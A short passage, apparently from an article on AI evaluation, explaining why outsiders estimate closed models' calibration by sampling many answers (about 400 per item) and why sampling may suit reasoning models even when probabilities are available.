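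Outsiders often can't see the probabilities that closed models assign to their answers, so they can't calculate a Brier score directly. They can estimate a model's chance of success by sampling many answers, but it takes about 400 samples per item to measure a rate near 50% to within five percentage points. Sampling may be necessary for reasoning models even when the probabilities are available, because a model that has written out its reasoning may assign nearly all the probability to one answer, then reach a different answer on a second attempt.
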